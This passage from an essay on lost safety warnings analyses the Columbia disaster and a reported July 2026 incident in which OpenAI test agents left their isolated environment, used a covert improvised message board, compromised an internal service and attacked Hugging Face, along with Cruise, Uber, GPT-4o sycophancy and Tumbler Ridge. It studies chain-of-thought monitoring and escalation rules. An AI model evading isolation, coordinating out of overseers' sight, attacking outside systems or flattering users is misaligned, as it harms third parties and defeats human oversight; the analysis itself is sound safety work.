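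That day Rocha wrote another e-mail, calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He mentioned NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe, and added, "Yes, it's that serious." He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. On January 23 Barbara Conte, from mission operations, offered to seek the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would still refuse without definite data. Conte still raised his concern with a flight director, who checked and called it "a dead issue".

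### A slide and a three-minute summary

Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage with a computer model called Crater, which predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the thickness of the tiles. Engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage from small pieces and did not account for the stronger lower layer of each tile. They also concluded from engineering judgment that the foam had not broken through the carbon panels.

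At 7 a.m. on January 24 the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the room that provided engineering support for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, later analyzed one of the slides, titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The slide gave the volume of the foam only at the bottom, as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. By that estimate the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests. The Board later put the figure at 400, still far outside the range where anyone had checked the model. Tufte thought the title should have called the models irrelevant.

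The team had also considered a slide saying that it still wanted pictures, but had dropped the idea the day before.

The briefing took 40 minutes. At 8 a.m. McCormack summarized it for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned possible "significant tile damage" and "a lot of uncertainty", but said the analysis did not show hot gas burning through. Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack said, "Right." Calvin Schomburg, an engineer managers trusted on tiles but not an expert on the carbon panels, then said he saw no danger. Some people listening by phone could not hear him. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the whole discussion.

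The engineers did not know that the wing had a hole in it. Their own analysis found no threat to the flight, and on January 26 Rocha accepted the last part of it. But most of them still wanted pictures. Their objection, that they did not know enough to rely on their own conclusion, got lost. Such an objection is particularly easy to lose when a manager asks only for the conclusion.

Columbia broke up on its return on February 1 after hot gas entered the wing through a damaged carbon panel, killing all seven people on board. NASA later worked out that another shuttle, Atlantis, could have reached the crew between February 10 and 15, before they ran out of the chemical that removed carbon dioxide from their air. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered such a rescue challenging but feasible if managers had known of the damage before January 22. Page's request came early enough for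 that, but Hale did not contact the military until January 22, so the five-day delay may have mattered as much as the cancellation.

### Where the objections were lost

Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organization's ordinary structure can keep people from learning things that nobody is hiding. Specialists understand only their own part of the work, and outsiders have to take their conclusions on trust. At each level, somebody summarizes those conclusions for the next and leaves out the assumptions behind them. McCormack mentioned the uncertainty to Ham, but did not tell her that the model had never been tested on anything near the size of the foam.

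All four kinds of failure occurred. Structural secrecy explains the briefing well, but not why Rocha did not send his e-mail.

| Date | What happened | How the objection failed |
|---|---|---|
| January 21 | Rocha e-mailed his engineering managers, but by Ham's account she never learned that his team wanted pictures | Undelivered |
| January 22 | Ham stopped the military request after Austin told her about it | Overruled, apparently without the technical reasons |
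| January 22 | Rocha did not send his second e-mail | Withheld |
| January 23 | The team dropped its slide about pictures | Withheld |
| January 24 | The slide's title reassured readers, and the model's main weakness came last | Softened |
| January 24 | McCormack mentioned uncertainty but agreed that the damage meant only repairs | Softened |
| Late January | An engineer at NASA's Langley center simulated landings with two flat tires and shared his worst results with only a few people | Undelivered |

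The January 22 decision is the hardest to classify. Ham overruled the contractor's engineers if Austin told her why they were worried, but if he told her only that somebody wanted pictures, she rejected a request without hearing the objection behind it.

The Langley engineer shared his favorable results with more people than his worst results, as the MUM effect would predict. Because managers trusted Schomburg, he could also reassure them directly, while the team's doubts went through other people.

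When the engineers withheld the two objections, they thought managers had already refused. Greater psychological safety might have encouraged Rocha to send the e-mail, and NASA later set up formal procedures for dissent. But a direct reply from Ham to the Debris Assessment Team would have told its members what she had decided and why, and given them something specific to dispute.

### How much a relay loses

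Suppose a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes it on intact 80 percent of the time, whatever the others do. The chance that it reaches the decision-maker intact is

0.8⁴ = 0.41.

Each person is fairly reliable, yet most warnings arrive damaged or not at all. Now suppose that the same warning also travels through four other people who are equally reliable. The chance that at least one copy arrives intact is

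1 − (1 − 0.41)² = 0.65.

| Arrangement | Chance that the warning arrives intact |
|---|---|
| One route through four people | 41% |
| One route through two people | 64% |
| Two independent routes, each through four people | 65% |
| Two routes through four people that share the last person | 61% |
| Three independent routes, each through four people | 79% |
| One route through four people, each 95% reliable | 81% |

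Removing two people from the route helps almost as much as adding a second route, and is often simpler. If the researcher can call the commander directly, nobody has to relay her warning.

The 65 percent figure assumes that the routes are independent, so that one failing does not make the other more likely to fail. They are not independent if one person can stop both or if both rely on the same faulty summary. If every route ends with the same person, and that person is 80 percent reliable, adding routes cannot raise the chance of success above 80 percent.

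People on separate routes must also have different reasons for dropping a warning. Suppose 30 percent of warnings contradict something everyone believes, and everyone drops those. If one route delivers 41 percent of all warnings, adding a second raises the total to only 58 percent. People who know about a second route may also try less hard, because they assume somebody else will report the problem.

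The three requests for pictures started separately, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted them as independent, but Ham could stop all of them, and managers along the way shared the belief that foam was harmless. On January 24, only McCormack stood between the Debris Assessment Team and Ham, so the length of the route wasn't the main problem.

The US Navy's nuclear reactor program uses more than one path to bring problems to decision-makers. Its leaders insist on hearing minority opinions, and if there are none, they expect managers to examine the proposal critically themselves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credits these practices, among others, for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The program also has unusually thorough training and independent technical review, so no one can tell from its record how much the extra paths contribute. The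 Board also cautions that backup warning systems make an organization more complex, which can itself cause failures.

### What a summary should keep

Leaders need other people to filter what reaches them, because a manager who passes on every concern can make the important one easy to miss. NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 shuttle hazards. At five minutes each, reading about all of them would take 450 hours, or more than eleven working weeks. Ham's team also had to deal with a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Most reports about foam had turned out to be minor, and none of the earlier strikes had been an emergency.

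Filtering failed at NASA because people removed the information that would have shown why this strike was different. A short summary can still preserve the claim, the name of the person making it, how confident they are, and what would change the conclusion. The claim has to include what the person wants done. The name lets a decision-maker call the source when a summary is unclear, which Ham could have done on January 22 if she had known who wanted the pictures. The confidence level needs a reason as well as a word or number, because "a lot of uncertainty" could describe almost any engineering estimate. Knowing what would change the conclusion helps the decision-maker see whether a quick check is possible.

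McCormack could have given Ham all four in his three minutes:

> Rodney Rocha's team thinks the wing is safe, but the team's model was tested only on pieces hundreds of times smaller than this foam. The team wants pictures of the wing before we rely on that conclusion, and visible damage would change it.

The researcher's warning fits in the same space. Whoever relays it can say that she wants the agent paused, that she once saw copies of it share passwords in testing, and that she thinks there is a 10 percent chance the released version still does. The message should also say that somebody could check the shared folder now, and give the commander the researcher's phone number.

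## OpenAI's agent break-in of July 2026: who knew what, and when

After both shuttle disasters, investigators questioned the people involved and published their testimony and e-mails. Nobody has yet done this for the break-in of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The main source, OpenAI's technical report of August 26, has only a few sentences about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

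### Decisions from May to July

Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with agents in other tests, but from mid-May they left messages for one another on an internal service. The table is based on OpenAI's account of what its staff learned and did.

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
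| June 27 | After a security alert, responders found agents using the board during a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had compromised it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, mainly from July 11 to 13 | OpenAI stopped the evaluation, informed Hugging Face and told the public on July 21 |

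According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5 did not know that the message board existed, although one of the company's own teams had seen an agent using it forty days earlier, in May. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom its members told, or whether any of them wanted to stop the agents. If none did, the leaders missed an observation, but nobody had yet formed an objection to raise with them. The team may have thought the agent's behavior was just another oddity in a training run.

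By June 27 a second group knew about the board. Axios wrote that the on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation could continue, but OpenAI used the word "advised", which suggests that somebody else received the advice and could have rejected it. OpenAI has not said who that was, or whether that person also heard about the messages.

The staff may have had a sensible reason to continue. The evaluation measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, so signs of hacking could have looked like the test working as intended. The June decision could also have been a misjudgment, or someone may have withheld an objection or argued for stopping and been overruled. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which until the company publishes the staff's reasoning. The word "required" hints that the run would continue unless somebody showed a need to stop it. Linda Ham had similarly asked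 whether pictures of Columbia's wing were required.

On July 5 the leaders thought they were dealing with a compromised service, and having it repaired was a reasonable response to that problem. If they had known about the messages, they might also have asked whether the agents would find another way to communicate. The agents found one on July 8, the day after testing resumed. OpenAI notes that the agents had been trained while the first board was available, and repairing the service could not change what they had learned. The leaders might still have resumed the tests, but they would have had a strong reason not to.

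OpenAI's early and later accounts of what its leaders knew are hard to reconcile. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported on a talk by OpenAI executives at the Black Hat security conference. By that account, OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and then removed the agents' ability to post them, which would mean that someone in charge knew about the board before testing resumed. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account released with the technical report, says that rebuilding the service cleared the board only as a side effect.

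The later version is more detailed, and it is embarrassing enough to be believable, since it means the leaders missed something their own staff had found twice. But it is less embarrassing than the alternative, that they knew about the messages and resumed testing anyway. If they did know, the failure on July 7 was one of judgment rather than communication.

OpenAI acted quickly once it connected its agents to the attack, but stopping everything took time. It blocked the evaluation on July 20, reported the shutdown of all work with that family of models by July 23, and ended training and use of the main model on July 25. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. Even a timely objection could not have stopped every copy unless someone knew where they were all running. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders find and halt evaluations across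 the company.

The two accounts of August 26 also differ on whether staff should have acted sooner. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account, it used "should" instead and added that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. "Should" comes closer to admitting a mistake than "could", which leaves open whether anyone made one. OpenAI does not say which signals it means, so the admission may concern May, June or both.

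### The e-mails to executives

On September 29, the New York Times reported on the two employees who had e-mailed top executives about poor monitoring. Business Standard reprinted the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Reporters saw the messages, so the account of the exchange does not depend on memory.

These objections appear to have been overruled, because the executives cited the release schedule, which had no bearing on whether the monitoring was adequate. There is some doubt, because the newspaper does not name the executives. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, reports that, according to staff, Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made most everyday security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If the e-mails went to other executives, they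 may never have reached whoever set the monitoring rules. But the executives who replied did so as if they could decide how fast the tests went.

OpenAI's account supports what the employees said about monitoring. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned about these agents.

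Better monitoring might also have changed less than the employees hoped. Staff had already seen the message board in May, and responders had found it in June after an alert. Another alert would have helped only if the people who received it had judged it differently or passed it to someone who would.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, 杨 reports. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. Internal channels would not have solved these two employees' problem, since they had reached top executives without using them.

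Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company acts on such reports immediately. If the researchers are right, employees' fear of speaking up was only part of the problem, because the researchers had no jobs at OpenAI to lose and did report what they found.

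More staff accounts appeared in November. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some employees had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. This weakens any claim that nobody at OpenAI spoke up, but the concerns were about the company's security in general and do not help explain the decisions of May and June.

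### Why the reasons are still missing

OpenAI hired outsiders to examine the incident, but not the decisions that matter most here. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to look only at July 7 to 13. Their review began on the day testing resumed, after the May observation, the June advice and the repair of July 5 and 6. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

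For that week, OpenAI gave METR's reviewers about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. It has also published extracts in which some agents decide that the attack is unethical and decline to join. Critics have objected that OpenAI's technical report contains no reasoning from any employee. The public therefore cannot read why the on-call staff let the run continue.

A respectable reason to leave people out of such a report is that publishing what an engineer said during an incident could teach the next engineer to say less, particularly in writing. But OpenAI could have described the staff's reasons without naming anyone. Lawyers may have influenced the omission. Outside counsel took part in the response, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often organize investigations this way to keep the findings confidential if someone sues,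 although OpenAI has not given this as its reason.

OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its processes and working practices had affected the response. It promised that the review would lead to further improvements but did not commit to publishing its findings. When a reporter asked why employees who knew about the message board had not told security leaders, a spokesperson repeated the sentence about hindsight. OpenAI has not published the reasoning since. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that in October the company fired safety staff who had been involved in the investigation.

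Courts may find out more about who knew what. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a suit that a nonprofit law group filed in California in September. The suit accuses OpenAI of failing to control hundreds of agents that the company "knew were running amok". Whether this is true depends partly on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The responders knew on June 27 that agents were communicating through the message board. OpenAI says that its leaders still did not know this on July 5, and that nobody at the company connected its agents to Hugging Face until July 20.

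California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If that description is accurate, the state did not get the internal messages that might explain the June decision. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

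These are one side's allegations, and a settlement could keep the evidence private. But if either case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can normally demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. The Challenger engineers' reasoning became public in a similar way, through questioning by a presidential commission.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most concrete change applies to its most severe alerts. These go at any hour to safety, security and research staff, who may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, so the pause could come about an hour after the flag. It is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded.

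The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under it, colleagues of the researcher on the 2:10 a.m. call would have to rule out that the agent was still sharing passwords, so she would not have to prove that it was. If they couldn't, they would have to stop the agent, even if she never spoke. This makes withheld and softened objections less harmful. The rule also suits internal tests, where pausing doesn't interrupt service to customers and the threshold for it should usually be low.

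Silence becomes dangerous again once a confident colleague declares the alert false, because anyone who disagrees must then contradict that person in front of the others as the deadline approaches. Alert fatigue may also make a team careless about clearing alerts. OpenAI could reduce both problems by having a second person check each clearance, or by sampling cleared alerts afterward to see how many were real.

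The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a false positive. The June 27 alert detected real activity, which responders traced to its source. If an alert is false only when nothing improper occurred, the rule would have led staff to pause the run. But if staff may also clear real activity that they consider harmless, they could have reached the same decision faster.

It is unclear whether the rule would have covered that alert. OpenAI describes the rule as part of the system that monitors chains of thought, whereas a cybersecurity tool raised the alarm in June. The rule also depends on the monitor catching the problem, because the 30 minutes begin only when an alert goes out. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of its new Astra model had found a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought reveals about possible misbehavior.

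### Triggers, teams and decision rights

The May observation called for a different remedy, because the people who saw the messages had no alert to clear. OpenAI says it is developing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The list's examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, and the team in May saw signs of both. The planned procedure also covers problems that employees notice themselves.

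Such a list is a good remedy for undelivered objections. It may also help people who think they need solid data before raising a problem, since an employee following a written rule doesn't have to claim that the agents are dangerous. But OpenAI wrote these examples after seeing what went wrong, so a different kind of misbehavior might match nothing on the list, and staff would again have to decide for themselves whether it mattered.

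OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in responding to misbehavior by its models. This could have mattered on July 5. Security engineers had good reason to focus on the damaged service, while someone who studied how models behave might have asked what the agents had been doing there and whether they would do it again. Such people can help only if they have the relevant facts. The responders from June 27 would have been the most useful to ask, and a rule could require anyone who approves a restart to check earlier alerts involving the same service.

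The last planned change is to name who can make each major decision, including pausing a run, isolating a system, notifying outsiders and approving a return to service. This would prevent a repeat of the uncertainty about June 27, when on-call staff "advised" somebody whom OpenAI has not identified. It would also give a worried employee a specific person to contact. But that person can still be wrong, and naming them does not require them to explain why they rejected an objection.

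In August OpenAI had the paging system and the 30-minute expectation in place, but it described most of the other changes as in development or planned. It has not published how often staff have paused an experiment under the new rule, or how many alerts they cleared that later turned out to be real. Those two figures would show fairly quickly whether the rule changes decisions. OpenAI said it was preparing a framework for reporting misalignment incidents to the public, but some safety researchers told Fortune that a voluntary framework would not go far enough.

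| Failure | Planned or adopted change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or softened doubt during an alert | Pause unless staff clear the alert within 30 minutes | Someone may still have to challenge a colleague who clears it |
| Undelivered observation, as in May | Required escalation of listed behaviors | Behavior that nobody has listed |
| Unclear authority, as in June | Named people to pause or restart | The named person may decide badly |
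| Objection overruled by executives, as with the e-mails | None | Executives can still put the schedule first |

OpenAI's executives made serious concessions to safety that dealt with the substance of the employees' complaint, but only after the attack. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, use tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

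Two internal bodies might have heard the complaint earlier: a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security independently. The published accounts do not show that the e-mails reached either one, and none of the changes would require executives to forward such a warning to them. If employees warned that a new kind of test lacked some other safeguard, executives could still give the same answer about the schedule.

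## Other AI cases, and what cases chosen after a disaster can show

OpenAI has published little of what its staff said before the break-in of July 2026. Four other AI cases have a fuller record and involve some of the same choices, including whether to tell outsiders, keep a system running or roll back a model. Silence was the main problem in only one of the four.

### Cruise: letting the video speak

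On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what staff had told regulators, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents.

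Matt Wood, a Cruise engineer, worked out from the car's data that it had moved again after the impact, and posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a chat channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m. where staff discussed the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that over 100 employees had received this information before the day's meetings with officials, but some of them may not have taken it in. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president who handled government affairs, is listed as attending the 6 a.m. meeting, but she told the lawyers that she first noticed the car's second movement while showing the video to an adviser to the mayor.

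At 9:05 a.m. a team prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. According to notes of the session, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly". The team planned for Wood to play a 45-second video that showed everything, then wait for questions, and wrote an answer in case the regulators asked about the dragging. When Wood played the video at 10:30 from his home computer, the connection kept failing, and NHTSA's staff did not see all of it. Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. A Cruise lawyer messaged a colleague afterward that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. At 11:30 much the same thing happened with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

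At least two people in the NHTSA meeting knew enough to say that it could not end yet because the regulators had not learned about the dragging. Neither did, so this was a withheld objection. Fear of a superior does not seem to explain their silence. The plan made silence normal because it relied on the regulators to ask about something they might not have seen. At 3:30 p.m. the video played properly for San Francisco officials, who noticed the movement and asked about it.

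Other failures in the case had different causes. Cruise's chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the report that NHTSA requires within a day didn't know either, and filed it without mentioning the dragging. At 12:40 p.m. safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until they were better at detecting a person underneath. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer overruled the staff because they thought the data didn't justify grounding the cars.

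One objection succeeded, so some staff at Cruise could evidently contradict a superior in the middle of a crisis. At about 1 a.m., before anyone had reported the dragging, Raman's boss wanted to start the regulators' briefings with a four-second clip in which the Cruise car did not appear. Raman and another colleague argued for the longest video then available, and the lawyers found no evidence that anyone showed the clip to a regulator.

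It is harder to say whether the silence in the briefings was deliberate. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, partly because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. But the company's leaders had decided that morning to keep their original public statement, and staff continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Several employees also said, mostly at second hand, that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

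In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Neither this nor the law firm's finding establishes the motives of the people in the briefings. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. If the silence was deliberate, psychological safety would not have ended it. A rule that somebody must state the worst known fact aloud would have helped whether or not the silence was deliberate, because leaving the fact out would have broken the rule.

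### Uber: an e-mail five days before a crash

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test operations, sent an 890-word e-mail to the head of the self-driving unit and to other executives and lawyers. He warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". Five days later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information, the news site that published the e-mail, checked Miller's claims with current and former employees.

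Miller also proposed putting a second person back in every car, after Uber had recently begun to let one safety operator ride alone, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the operator in Tempe had been looking at her phone, and criticized Uber's supervision of its operators. A second person might well have noticed Herzberg or told the operator to watch the road.

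Miller raised his objection and did not soften it. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* repeats a newspaper's report that no executive answered him and that he left the company three days after writing. The executives overruled him if they read the e-mail and let testing continue, but his objection was undelivered if those who could have stopped the tests had not read it. Five days may have been too short to hire and train more operators, but it was long enough to pause the tests or at least reply. If someone had replied, even to refuse, Miller would have learned which had happened while he could still act.

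### GPT-4o: testers against metrics

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

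Before the release, automated tests of the model's behavior looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and no test that could block a release measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

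The New York Times gives the testers more credit. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel for discussing sycophancy. The company overruled the testers' objection in either account, but the objection was vague, and perhaps softened, if OpenAI is right, and specific if the employees are right.

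In both accounts, the decision-makers relied on evidence that could not show whether the testers were right. People like flattery, so users would have rated the update highly whether it was more useful or merely more flattering. The employees told the newspaper that users were also more likely to come back daily, but flattery could explain that too. Somebody could have raised this problem at the time, without any data about sycophancy, by asking what result the user test would have shown if the testers were right.

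The rollback was only partly successful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing some of the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep. The company also promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user tests look good. This promise directly addresses what went wrong, because an impression such as "slightly off" would count against a release before anyone could measure the problem.

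### Tumbler Ridge: whether to tell the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. About eight months earlier, Van Rootselaar had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, an automated system flagged the posts and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it.

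This decision concerned a dangerous user rather than a malfunctioning model, but the choice of whether to notify outsiders was similar. The Verge writes that several employees thought the posts could lead to real violence and encouraged company leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders declined. Fortune (2026) instead describes the staff group as deciding against a report, in which case the worried employees lost an argument among colleagues. Nobody has published the discussion, so it is hard to tell how strongly they put their case.

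OpenAI said it did not report the activity because it did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It also worries about reporting too many people, and Seek Your Sounds cites its explanation that a visit from the police can be distressing. Those concerns are real, but an early warning could hardly meet a standard that requires the risk to be "imminent". An attack eight months away is not imminent, so the employees could have been right about the danger and their warning would still not have met the standard.

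After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Canadian police. The provincial government says company representatives met its officials the day after the shooting, at a previously planned meeting, and did not mention the account. It is unclear whether those representatives knew about it. In April, Altman apologized to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

| Case | Time available | Who objected, and how | What the company decided | Kind of failure |
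|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Under 7 hours from Wood's message to the NHTSA briefing | Nobody, during the briefings | Play the video and wait for questions | Mainly withheld |
| Uber | 5 days | A manager, by e-mail to executives and lawyers | Testing continued | Overruled or undelivered |
| GPT-4o | Until a planned release | Expert testers, who said the model felt off | Release it, then roll it back within days | Overruled, perhaps after softening |
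| Tumbler Ridge | About 8 months before the attack | Several employees, in an internal debate | Ban the account without telling the police | Overruled, by most accounts |

### Judging a decision after the outcome

All four warnings look better now than they could have at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those he told of the British victory gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff then told other people the result but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing it still raised their estimates, and they also considered the facts that fitted the result more relevant. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable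 once it has happened.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 how this affects judgments about precautions. They asked one group whether a city should pay to guard against a possible flood, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A second group heard the same evidence but also learned that a flood had happened, and a majority called the city negligent for not having paid.

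People judge decisions by their results even when they have been told the odds, so hindsight cannot distort their estimate of them. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, including everything the decision-maker had known. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well. The students they asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the same effect. Baron and Hershey called this *outcome bias*.

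Cruise's decision not to ground its cars shows how easily results can distort our judgment of a decision. When the company finally paused its driverless service more than three weeks later, it told NHTSA that no new incident on the road had prompted the pause. Anyone judging by results would have to say that Vogt was right to keep the cars running. If a second car had dragged someone during those weeks, the engineers' question would now be widely remembered as an ignored warning, even though Vogt would have had the same information when he answered it.

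An outcome can still be fair evidence when nobody knew the odds. A death five days after Miller's e-mail makes it more likely that Uber's tests were dangerous. It does not show that the executives could have known how dangerous the tests were, or that this death was likely that week.

The criticism of Cruise's report to NHTSA depends least on hindsight, because the rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash, and Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed. The Tumbler Ridge decision is much harder to judge, because most people who write about violence never kill anyone.

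Suppose OpenAI's staff review 5,000 accounts a year for descriptions of violence, and one of those users would go on to commit a massacre. If the police could always prevent it, reporting all 5,000 would be worthwhile as long as each needless report did less than 1/5,000 of the harm of a massacre. If the police could prevent only one massacre in ten, the limit would fall to 1/50,000. Reporting everyone might still be the right policy, because a massacre is so terrible, but it would mean needlessly reporting 4,999 people a year to the police, and someone who starts from the one user who killed will overlook them.

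### The objections that nobody hears about

Selection affects which cases people read about, in addition to the hindsight and outcome bias that distort how they read them. Miller's e-mail became news nine months after he wrote it because a car had killed someone. Without the crash, it would probably have stayed in its recipients' inboxes, along with any other alarming messages Uber's managers received that year.

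Two imaginary companies illustrate how this affects the evidence. Each has had 26 disasters, and investigators found that someone had objected before 12 of them.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled objections followed by disaster | 12 | 12 |
| Disasters without any objection | 14 | 14 |
| Overruled objections followed by no disaster | 288 | 588 |
| Other decisions followed by no disaster | 686 | 686 |
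| Risk after an overruled objection | 12/300 = 4% | 12/600 = 2% |
| Risk without any objection | 14/700 = 2% | 14/700 = 2% |

At company A, the risk of disaster doubles when somebody objects. At company B it stays the same, because staff object to safe plans as readily as to dangerous ones. If a pause costs 3 percent as much as a disaster and reliably prevents it, company A should pause whenever somebody objects, and company B should not. The disasters at the two companies look identical, so an investigator who studies only disasters can't tell which company is which without also looking at the cases in which nothing happened. NASA and Thiokol managers made a similar mistake before the Challenger launch, when they compared only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged.

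Claims about silence have the same problem, as Robert Baron's criticism of groupthink case studies implied. In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Luu argues that the behavior the report condemns is normal at technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open than Cruise. If so, silence alone does not explain why this incident ended so badly. Silence may still be harmful even if it rarely leads to disaster, but studying only disasters cannot show how harmful it is.

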